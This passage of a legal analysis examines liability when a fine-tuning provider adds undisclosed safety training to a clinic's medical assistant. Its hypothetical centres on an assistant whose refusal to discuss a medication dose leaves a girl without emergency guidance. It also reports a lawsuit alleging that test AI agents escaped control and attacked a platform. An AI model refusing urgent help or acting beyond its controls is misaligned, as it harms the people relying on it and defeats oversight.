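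How this applies to safety training depends on what the provider does with the clinic's file. If the provider adds 250 generic examples, it uses the patient data much as it would in the job the clinic ordered, although the clinic's instructions may not cover the added purpose. Eiras and colleagues' format matching makes more use of the data, because a second model also processes some of the clinic's examples. A provider that kept the file to improve its safety data for other customers would clearly be using the data for its own purposes.

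The clinic could authorize the first two uses in its contract, so a clear general notice might be enough if it forms part of the clinic's instructions. Saying nothing about these uses would not count as an instruction. Even when EU or national law requires a processor to go beyond its instructions, the processor must normally tell the controller first, so a provider that called its safety training legally necessary would still have to disclose it.

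A provider that ignores its instructions may also have to compensate patients for any resulting harm. In the United States, federal health-privacy rules similarly let a clinic's contractors use patient records only as their agreement or the law allows.

### Deception and contracts in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC has used Section 5 to protect small businesses as well as consumers.

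A false statement is the clearest violation. Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI have both said they don't secretly change customers' training. A provider that said this and then secretly added safety examples would have little defense, because the examples could change what the customer's model does.

Saying nothing about the added training is less clearly illegal. In a 1984 case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel, the commission decided that the company's failure to warn customers properly was unfair but not deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A customer can't easily avoid the effects of training data it doesn't know about. The provider could argue that safety training prevents more harm than it causes, but it would also have to show that keeping the training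 secret had benefits.

Only the commission can enforce the FTC Act, so the clinic would sue under state law, for example for breach of contract or misrepresentation. Its contract probably limits what it can recover, since business terms for online services often cap the provider's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the clinic had paid the provider $8,000 in that time and owed the girl's family $600,000, it could recover at most $8,000 under such a cap.

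The provider could lose that protection by staying silent. California law doesn't let companies use contracts to escape responsibility for their own fraud or willful injury. In 2025 the state's Supreme Court ruled in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* that this rule also covers clauses that limit damages for willful injury rather than exclude them. If the clinic could show that the provider had deliberately hidden a change it knew might do harm, the cap might not apply. It would usually still apply to an ordinary breach of contract.

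### The patient's claim in California

The girl never signed the contract between the clinic and the AI company, so the contract's liability cap doesn't bind her. She could sue the clinic for negligence because it let an assistant answer urgent questions at night without making sure the assistant sent emergencies to a person. She could also sue the AI company for negligence or for selling a defective product. US law is less settled than EU law on whether software is a product. A federal judge in Florida let some product claims against Character.AI proceed in 2025, but that early ruling doesn't decide the question for California.

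Under California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This would apply to both the clinic and the AI company, regardless of which one counts as having modified the system. The law doesn't make anyone automatically liable, and both can still dispute whether the refusal caused the injury, whether they could have foreseen it, and how much of the blame is theirs.

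California's attorney general is testing how far existing state law reaches in a suit filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions. The case concerns the July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but publicly disclosed only 27.

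These are allegations, and the suit isn't about fine-tuning. But the state objects to both weak safeguards and misleading statements about them, so fixing one may not protect a provider from a claim about the other. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 1,000 fine-tuning customers who received a misleading statement, a provider could owe $2.5 million.

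### Federal purchasing rules

The US government has stricter disclosure rules for AI it buys. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the order, developers shouldn't intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Disclosing such a judgment may therefore make it acceptable.

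In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04 on how agencies should apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documentation, such as an acceptable-use policy and a description of the model or its data. They can also ask for more detail, including what the vendor did after the model's initial training. The memorandum gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures.

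If the clinic belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, the provider might have to describe the safety data to win the contract. Examples that teach the model to refuse questions about drug doses aren't obviously ideological, but examples about race, gender or politics could be. These rules don't protect a private clinic, which would have to ask for similar terms in its own contract.

### What disclosure would change

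The table compares the three levels of openness in the clinic's case. Most of the entries are inferences from the rules above.

| | Silent addition | General notice | Per-job disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl's claim in the EU | She can sue both companies | Same | Same |
| EU duty to inform the clinic | Probably broken | Probably met, unless the assistant is high-risk | Most likely met |
| Patient data | Added purpose may lack an instruction | Allowed if the notice is part of the clinic's instructions | Easiest to justify |
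| US deception claim | Strong if the provider denied making changes, weaker if it said nothing | Weak if the notice is clear | Very weak if the figures are accurate |
| Clinic's claim against the provider | Strongest, and might defeat the liability cap | Weaker, because the clinic could have asked questions | Weakest, especially if the clinic approved the data |

Disclosure mainly affects how responsibility is divided between the two companies. It wouldn't excuse either of them from liability to the injured girl, but it could prevent the injury. If the clinic knew that the provider had added refusals about large doses, it could test the assistant on questions about poisoning before launch. Skipping those tests would then be harder to justify, so a clinic that receives per-job disclosure takes on more of the responsibility for testing.

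A general notice buried in long terms might give the provider much of the legal benefit of disclosure without helping the clinic. A clinic that read "We may add safety data" wouldn't know from it to check how the model answers questions about overdoses. A court or regulator might also consider such a notice too vague or too hard to find, particularly if the provider's marketing suggested that it trained only on the customer's data.

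### When the provider adds nothing

Now suppose the provider adds no safety examples and the tuned assistant tells the father that ten tablets are harmless. The girl's claim against the clinic is at least as strong as before. Her claim against the provider is weaker, because the provider can argue that the bad advice came from the clinic's data and its decision to use the model for urgent questions. EU law gives component makers a defense meant for this kind of argument.

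No law in the EU or the United States specifically requires a provider to add safety examples to a customer's fine-tuning job. In the European Commission's view, companies with the most capable models must keep reducing systemic risks throughout a model's life. But they can choose how, and screening or testing might be enough. Bad medical advice given to one family also probably isn't a systemic risk under the EU AI Act.

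The AI company could still be liable, because it controls the training and knows that even harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. Hacker and Holweg argue that the original developer generally isn't responsible for risks that arise only from a customer's use, unless it failed to warn about known limitations. If the company sold fine-tuning to a clinic without a warning, or implied that the original safeguards would survive, the girl could argue that this was a defect under EU law or negligence under California law. Terms that make the customer responsible for safety, as AWS's do, would help the company against a claim by the clinic but not one by the girl.

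In a US court, she might also argue that the company should have used a safer design, since adding a few hundred examples costs very little. She would have to show that those examples would have prevented the bad advice. Interleaved data did not reduce harmful medical answers in Kaczér and colleagues' smaller model. Refusal examples might have stopped the assistant from discussing the dose, but it could then have given the same refusal that injured the girl in the first version of the case.

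The girl needed an answer that sent her father to emergency care. The provider could have added examples of such answers instead of refusals, and the clinic could have routed every message about swallowed medication to a nurse. The clinic would probably have caught either failure by trying 50 urgent questions from its own records before launch.
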